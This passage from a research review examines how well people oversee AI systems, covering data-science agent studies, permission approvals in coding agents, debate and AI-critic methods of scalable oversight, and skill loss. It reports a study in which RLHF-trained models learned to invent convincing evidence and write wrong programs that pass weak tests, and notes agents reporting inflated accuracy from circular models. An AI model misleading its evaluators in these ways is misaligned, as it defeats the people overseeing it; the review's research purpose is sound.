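Ma and colleagues surveyed their 20 professionals about their data-science experience before the task and graded the notebooks separately, rather than rating both expertise and success from one transcript. The task, taken from a hiring test for data scientists, was to predict which employees would leave, from data that didn't record who had left. Participants had half an hour to do it with an agent, whereas job applicants normally had several days without AI.

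Label leakage can make a useless model look excellent. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees will leave, but nobody knows which ones. An AI agent labels the 100 people who spend the least time in meetings as leavers, then trains a model to predict those labels from data that include time spent in meetings. The model learns the agent's rule, so its predictions match the labels almost every time. If time in meetings has nothing to do with leaving, only about ten of the 100 people it identifies will actually leave, no better than picking names at random.

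Excluding the variables that define the label from the prediction would remove the circularity, but testing against an invented label still can't show whether the model would predict real departures, and a careful analyst would have to say so. When the researchers gave an agent the whole brief in one prompt, it built the circular model by default and reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on a survey of their years of experience, frequency of use and confidence in seven data-science skills. They scored validity on how the notebook dealt with the missing outcome, whether its substitute for that outcome was reasonable, and whether it avoided label leakage and a similar error in testing the model. They scored understanding from what participants said during the task and in an interview afterwards.

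| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a complete analysis with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which variables their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained a model with label leakage and didn't notice | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete on average, while experts' were somewhat more valid. Only two participants noticed or avoided the label leakage. Both were experts, but most of the experts who trained a model missed it. Participants couldn't rely on a second AI model to catch it either. When two of the researchers checked grades suggested by GPT-5.6-Terra, they changed 15 of its 160 scores, mostly because it had missed modelling flaws such as label leakage.

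Experts' understanding scores averaged 51%, but some experts had the highest scores in the study and three of the eight scored zero. Those three had largely handed the work over to the agent. One gave it to three subagents (agents directed by the main one), looked at none of the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result. He said he doesn't verify thousands of lines of code in his normal work. Like the pilots who missed malfunctions they could have recognised, these experts had relevant knowledge but didn't apply it to the agent's work.

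Three experts and five novices couldn't say afterwards whether the dataset recorded who had left, although the brief stated that it didn't.

Two participants asked AI to check their work and still missed the label leakage. One had agents criticise each other. The other, the designer, asked whether his notebook met the requirements, which was particularly unlikely to reveal the error because a notebook can meet every listed requirement and still contain a circular model.

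The researchers also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who hadn't adopted the software it was meant to study. Nobody, including the experts, noticed that the text discussed the meaning of a negative correlation when the correlations were close to zero (around −0.005). Catching this error required comparing the text with the numbers. So some errors that people miss in an agent's work may be ones they would also miss in a colleague's.

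#### Trust and confidence

Participants who said beforehand that they were comfortable delegating to AI were later more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the agent (0.53), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial also misjudged AI's effect on their work. Employees' ratings of an agent's work may therefore reflect their attitude to AI more than the quality of the work.

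People's descriptions of how closely they supervise may be unreliable too. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control in the session than they said they normally would, and none kept more. Among the experts, three kept less and five kept more. The question was about their usual work, so some of the difference may come from facing an unfamiliar task.

All of these results are tentative. Four of seven experts could explain their models, compared with one of ten novices, but even a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the groups were equally able. Everyone also did the same task under the same short deadline, and Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

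### Finishing the work and understanding it

The clearest pattern in the study was a trade-off between finishing the notebook and understanding it. Participants who kept more control completed less of it (a correlation of −0.59) but understood it better (0.73). The seven with the best understanding completed 30% of the notebook on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score.

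Staying involved was less useful for people who knew little about the subject. One designer spent the session asking the agent about concepts, finished none of the notebook and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. Another participant described the opposite problem, that when an agent generates a lot of code at once, the code becomes hard to understand, let alone fix.

These correlations don't prove that delegating reduces understanding, because people who understood less may have delegated more. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools, both using GPT-4.1. They had up to 50 minutes to program a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines,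 so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Students with the agent produced more accurate websites and finished sooner than students with the chatbot. They then answered 12 questions about their code without looking at it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain part changed. They did much worse than students with the chatbot, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence that delegating the writing of code causes people to understand it less than the correlations in the professional study are.

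The agent would also have made it hard for a teacher or employer to tell the strong programmers from the weak ones by looking only at their websites. Students who had done better on a quiz about web programming made better websites with the chatbot, but not with the agent, because nearly all the websites made with the agent scored highly. In both groups, students who had done better on the quiz understood their code better.

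It is less clear whether poorer understanding made students worse at later work. All students had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better overall, since they started with more working code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first website, the agent group did worse. But the agent had affected that quality, so random assignment no longer ensures that the adjusted comparison is fair. A better starting point may help more than better understanding when the change is small, but less when it is large.

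Students didn't know they would have to answer questions or extend the code, so those with the agent had little reason to study the code. Someone who expects to maintain a program might read it more carefully. Those who pasted in the task or automatically accepted edits understood less, but they may also have been less interested from the start. Students understood their code less well with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy to use.

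The time available might also affect how much technical experience helps people using AI. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) describes a course in which 36 graduate students analysed data with Google's Gemini. On tasks of about 15 minutes, students with more technical experience did significantly better than novices only when both groups worked without AI. On homework, where students had much more time and all had access to AI, technical experience still predicted higher grades (P = 0.041), but familiarity with language models didn't.

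This fits the idea that short deadlines favour beginners, which the workplace experiments couldn't test. But the homework used different data from the timed tasks, and no group did it without AI, so time may not explain the difference. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but in a class this small it may still have existed.

The finding about AI familiarity seems to conflict with Anand and Idan's study, in which skill with ChatGPT, not prior knowledge, predicted who gained. But Anand and Idan looked at how well people prompted and checked, whereas these students rated their own familiarity. Someone who often uses chatbots isn't necessarily good at using them for data analysis.

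Experienced students and novices used AI about equally often, in roughly 36% of the steps in their work, but for somewhat different reasons. About 64% of novices' requests for a plan or an improvement came when they had run into difficulty, compared with 43% for experienced students. Students of all levels often missed chances to have the AI explain or evaluate something. These figures are rough because a model labelled the logs, and its labels for students' use of AI were right in only 71% of the cases a researcher checked.

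### How supervision changes with practice

Practice with an agent seems to change how people supervise it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows a prompt), compared with 5% for newer users.

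Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations could account for part of the pattern. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission by default, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more intervention.

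The analysis covered people who signed up after mid-September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the beginning. To show that practice changed people's behaviour, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time.

Interruptions are also a crude measure of oversight. When Anthropic had a model classify the reasons for them, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The data don't show how many mistakes users failed to stop, so it's unclear whether interrupting 9% of turns was enough.

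Practice here means familiarity with Claude Code, not knowledge of the task. The two may be hard to separate in programming, because most users are programmers and can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approving each action may be slower in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

In a survey described in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), most people who didn't use agents said they would delegate only small, well-defined tasks, while almost all heavy users were comfortable delegating substantial programming tasks and much more of the decision-making. These are self-reports, and the professionals in the data-science study didn't always behave as they had said they would.

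#### Approving without checking

Users who are asked to approve every action may not check each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently paid attention to some decisions. A plan is easier than a technical command to compare with what the user wants, and a mistake in it can affect everything that follows. Most permission requests are also harmless, so approving nearly all of them may often be right.

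Anthropic hired a research firm to test whether people would catch a harmful request. The firm gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and, at some point in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline resembles the complacency that researchers found among people monitoring reliable automation. But the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who were already approving them fastest. The testers had no real project to protect, and Anthropic doesn't report whether better programmers caught more. It published the results while promoting an automated replacement for these requests.

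In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checks the default for individual and team accounts, so many new users now start with an agent that seldom asks for permission. Earlier users tended to adopt this setup only after practice. It is not known whether new users will also learn to interrupt the agent at the right moment.

The public sessions suggest that most correction happens after the agent has finished a task. In Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude or pushed back against it on about half of all prompts, mostly by asking for changes or reporting that something didn't work. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The two datasets cover different users and periods, so neither shows how often agents ask for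 guidance in general.

Frequent objections from users didn't mean that the code was safe. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code as when they wrote some themselves. Yet code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything had 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote it all.

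These warnings came from a program that scans code for known types of flaw, so they don't depend on a model's rating of the session. However, people may give agents different kinds of code to write, and some warnings may be false alarms. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that users can see when a button doesn't work but need some knowledge of security to see that a working program is unsafe.

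### Failures that users notice

These studies make it easier to interpret the paradox that Potts and Sudhof found in ChatGPT conversations, where the most fluent users had more failures but noticed a larger share of them. Potts and Sudhof sampled about 1,000 conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Most were ordinary chats rather than work with agents, and the newest model was GPT-4.1-mini.

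A model classified 93% of the most fluent users' conversations as collaborative, meaning that the users refined their goals and questioned the answers as they went. The figure was under 1% for the least fluent users, who typically accepted the answers they got. The most fluent users also attempted much more complex tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

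Noticing a larger share of failures doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer of them. Multiplying the study's percentages shows that failures were entirely invisible in about 14% of all conversations for the most fluent users and 21% for the least fluent. Including conversations with both visible and invisible failures changes these figures to about 26% and 21%. On this broader count, fluent users encountered hidden failures slightly more often, probably because their tasks were harder.

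In a statistical model that adjusted for complexity, subject and conversation length, greater fluency predicted both more success and more visible failures. This supports the idea that fluent users are more effective at comparable work. But persistence makes conversations longer, so adjusting for length removes some of the effect of the behaviour the study is about.

The study measured people's skill at using AI, not their knowledge of the subjects they discussed. Someone who habitually questions a chatbot can catch a contradiction or an answer to the wrong question in almost any field. Catching a false statement that the model makes confidently and consistently usually takes knowledge of the subject or a reliable source to check it against.

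## Non-experts judging answers they could not have produced

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of answers, so errors that the judges miss can affect how a model behaves for everyone who uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

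Having non-experts judge answers works only if they can recognise a good one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, concluded that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate models' work without help. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors.

### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising a model that knows more than any expert are hard to test, because nobody can mark the results. Cotra suggested a way to test them in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which is why the design is called sandwiching. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. Once they think they have succeeded, experts score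 the results, and the researchers improve the method and try again. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then check.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with a model instead of training it, and the researchers used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts for scoring. Some were exam questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

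On the exam questions, people averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model alone scored 66% at best. On the stories, people averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored at most 67% alone. The model was far weaker than current ones, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They also come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth from each group who did better alone than the model and so didn't count as a non-expert under the study's design. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which isn't possible when supervising a model on unsolved problems.

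Participants said it helped to ask the model about separate facts and to restart the chat to see whether it contradicted itself. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer chats. The paper suggests another explanation, that people did well by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

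A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose people know the answers to a share K of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Their score alone then gives K:

K + (1−K)/4 = 0.572, so K ≈ 0.43

If they copy the model on the remaining 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, as it was overall when asked directly, their score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

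This is almost exactly what people using the model scored. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that people always know what they know and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the rest. Still, it shows that a person and a model together can beat either one alone even if the person never evaluates the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more of what people know.

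### Two advisers who disagree

A non-expert might judge an answer better with a second adviser who has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, training models to win debates would also train them to tell the truth.

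In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, who argued about difficult questions on science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to defend either the right answer or a wrong one.

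Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser (P = 0.04). Single advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes with one adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal key evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate made no clear difference (78% against 80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

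In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' results by generating several arguments and choosing the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no AI adviser, 78% with one and 88% with a debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. This is a reason to hope debate will keep working as models improve, though the researchers didn't repeat this comparison with human judges.

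Hiding the story from judges is a convenient way to make them non-experts, but real non-experts lack much more than access to a text. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a sentence from it, whereas someone who knows no surgery may not understand a sentence from a surgical textbook, or may not see why it matters. The genuine quotations also gave judges something to rely on, like the gauges in the flight simulators. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story.

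### Debates about the real world

Later experiments used questions about real facts, on which judges may already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. Debate raised their accuracy by about seven points, while the single adviser slightly lowered it. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time.

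*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used much newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. Guessing would score 50% in every row of the table.

| Experiment | Before or without advice | After one adviser | After a debate |
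|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (one adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (one adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

The improvement from 41% to 58% is statistically significant, but the judges in that group started out worse than chance, so some could have improved just by guessing again. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that 58% is better than guessing or better than the 49% after one adviser.

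Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues took votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Debate worked less well in the two newer experiments than in the ones about stories. The experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the debaters could no longer quote from a single text containing the answer.

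### Is it better to copy the model?

In all four experiments, the single adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, but a judge who always agreed with the adviser would score only about 50%, and real models are usually right more often than that.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 900 right. Someone who copies it also gets 900 right and accepts all 100 errors. Now suppose two debaters argue over every question and the judge is right 88% of the time, whether or not the model's answer was correct. The judge gets only 880 right and rejects 108 of the model's correct answers, but accepts just 12 of its errors. Debate would lower accuracy slightly while making oversight much better, which could be worthwhile if errors are dangerous and good answers are easy to replace.

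Recchia and colleagues made this comparison more realistic by using models that were right 75% of the time and telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. After chatting, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than the model.

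Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help people on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. The calculation above suggests this kind of benefit, but the experiment used a single round of written arguments, not a full debate.

In the second experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. The average score was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Even after their research, participants were about as accurate as if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

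Researching the question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have treated each one they confirmed as evidence for the conclusion. A supervisor who spends 20 minutes checking can therefore be more misled than one who doesn't check.

Ten other people did the same task without AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with about five. Two of them beat everyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, although ten people are too few to be sure.

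### Did the judges' expertise matter?

These experiments show that some non-experts can judge answers they couldn't have produced. They give little evidence of how much better experts would do, because none compared experts with non-experts on the same debates. Michael and colleagues found that their judges varied widely in skill, and the better half were right in at least 90% of human debates. Since nobody could know the stories in advance, that skill must have come from reading arguments well rather than knowing the subject.

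Recchia and colleagues asked their 106 participants about experience in medicine, law and invented languages, and none of the three significantly predicted how well they did. However, the analysis estimated one average effect of each kind of experience across all the questions, so the questions about law and Lojban would have diluted a nurse's advantage on surgery questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that domain expertise doesn't help.

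There is a little more evidence on how the gap between judge and model affects oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight and found that all of them failed more often as the supervised system became stronger, though debate held up best. A non-expert probably faces a wider gap than an expert does, so expertise should help, but no experiment with human judges has yet measured by how much.

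### AI critics

A developer can have a model point out errors in an answer instead of staging a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's criticisms found more flaws in answers without taking much longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

McAleese and colleagues tested this on code at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into some of the code so that it contained known errors. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

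The researchers thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by a lack of domain knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works. So even experienced programmers can be non-experts on part of a program.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. They wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. Deciding whether a reported bug is real is easier than searching a whole program for bugs, but it can still take expertise. The study didn't test whether reviewers who knew the relevant library were better at judging the reported bugs.

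In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had called flawless. When it reported one, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without CriticGPT's help, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that badly only 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The results still show that one person's approval is an unreliable basis for training.

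### Training a model to win approval

If judges regularly miss certain errors, training a model on their approval can teach it to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs.

They trained the first model in two ways. One used a reward based on people's ratings of similar answers, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

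People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a story, with the story available to consult, and ten minutes for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose sharply.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
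|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the first model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. Nobody had told either model to deceive people. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

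The result for programs is partly due to the experimental setup, because the reward was deliberately designed to imitate a weak check. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a developer might catch the problem by giving evaluators more time. But two of the three rewards came from real human judgements, and one of those two drew on a widely used source of training data.

Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so they can't say whether experts would have been harder to fool. The evaluators who judged programs were experienced in Python, and those who judged stories could look up the relevant passage, but both groups were short of time. An expert who has ten minutes to review a difficult program may have to rely on the same shortcuts as someone who knows much less.

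### Is checking easier than producing?

McAleese and colleagues say human feedback succeeds partly because evaluating an answer is usually easier than writing a good one. Khan and colleagues describe a similar assumption as fundamental to using weaker judges to supervise stronger models. Some answers are clearly easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

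Checking is harder when the answer is that something has no errors. No single observation can prove that a program is sound in the way that one bug proves it faulty. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves. For tasks like that, the best check may be to do the work again and compare the results.

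Someone who doesn't know the tax rules can't check a tax return, even if checking one is easier than preparing one. Debates and critics help by replacing a search for errors with a narrower question, such as whether a particular deduction is allowed, but the non-expert still has to judge the answer. Khan and colleagues note that a criticism can itself be hard to evaluate, in which case the judge may need a criticism of the criticism.

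The check also has to measure what people want. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes someone who asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator but doesn't understand their own needs well enough to ask the right questions. That person might confirm that the design produces power but never ask whether someone could turn it into a weapon. Domain expertise matters before any checking starts, because it helps people know what to check for.

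Finally, the argument assumes that the model hasn't learned to pass the check without doing the work properly. Wen and colleagues' results weaken this assumption most. A few simple tests may be a reasonable check on a program written by someone who was honestly trying to get it right, but they are much less informative once a developer has trained a model to pass similar tests.

#### Proofs that a computer can check

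Mathematics comes closest to meeting all these conditions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, in November 2026. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

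The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. These formulas differ only in a sign, but as the grid grows, the determinant stays fairly easy to calculate. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

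Once Lean has accepted the proof, someone can rely on the result without following the argument. Lean rejects any invalid step, however persuasive, unless Lean itself has a fault. Style doesn't affect the check, so a model gains nothing by making the proof sound convincing.

The reader still needs expertise to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, and that the proof doesn't assume anything extra. If the definitions accidentally ruled out negative numbers in the calculation, for example, Lean would be checking a much easier theorem that mathematicians have known since the 1980s. But the definitions are far shorter than the proof, and many experts can check them independently instead of working through thousands of steps.

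#### An analysis with no agreed answer

Suppose a company asks a model whether to redesign its website, and the model recommends a new layout in a 20-page report. Software can recalculate the figures, and a careful reader can compare the quotations with their sources. Neither check shows whether the model chose a sensible measure of success or left out the customers most likely to dislike the change. The report could pass both checks and still rest on a basic mistake, as the notebooks with label leakage did.

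An expert would be more likely to ask about such things, but expertise may not be enough to judge the recommendation itself. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and compares the results. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests tried to predict the outcomes of 50 past tests and did no better than chance. Even when they were highly confident, they were right only 49.3% of the time.

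This is an extreme case, because predicting how thousands of strangers will react to a design is harder than judging most analyses. It also shows that agreement among experienced people can be a poor substitute for evidence. The company can run its own A/B test before it adopts the new layout, but if it is advised to merge with a competitor, it will see only the result of whichever choice it makes.

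## Keeping overseers competent: skill loss, training and the EU AI Act

Most people who can spot a mistake in an AI system's work learned how by doing that work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes this practice away. Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, and emergencies usually require more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge thought the first operators of automated plants would cope because they had run plants by hand, but their successors would lack that experience.

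### Doctors who had grown used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the tool was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months or so before and after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

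| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the later period, detection was about 3 points higher with AI than without it, but both rates were below the original one. Looking only at the later period would therefore overstate the benefit of AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have done this.

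The study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes at the same time may have affected the results. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways, and busier doctors may have been less thorough.

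The fall was also uneven. Rates went from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, so the women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Regression to the mean could explain why the centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, but it would have raised rates at the centres that started low, and those fell slightly too.

Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and in an interview published by The Hospitalist, two of the researchers called the drop "a genuine change in behavior". If they are right, the problem is closer to the complacency seen in pilots than to the fading skills Bainbridge described, and refresher courses might do little to help. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas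 per colonoscopy as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), so the growths they missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones, although the estimate for advanced adenomas is imprecise.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Someone new to a skill risks never acquiring it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) none of them had used. Most were experienced programmers and novices only in this library. They had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without using AI.

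According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

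The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
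| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged about 33%. Participants chose their own approach, so the more able or more curious may have asked better questions. The highest scorers let the AI write code and then took the time to understand it, but there were only two of them, so their result is very weak evidence.

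Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Their 132 participants solved puzzles alone, then with optional AI hints for some of them, then alone again. People who had asked for hints on more than 40% of the puzzles later put 4.15 of six objects in the right place on average, compared with 4.99 for people who had started at a similar level and used no hints. The heavy users were also slower. Light users did no worse than similar people who had used no hints.

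This experiment randomised access to AI, but not how much people used it. Being offered detailed hints made no clear difference to later performance on average, but it may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants. Afterwards, the stronger half of those offered detailed hints placed 2.6 more objects correctly per minute than the weaker half, compared with a gap of 1.5 among people who never had AI. Stronger participants tended to think for longer before asking for help. The result is tentative because each half had only about 20 people, but it suggests that AI can widen the gap in what people can do alone even when it narrows the gap in what they produce with it.

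#### When AI teaches

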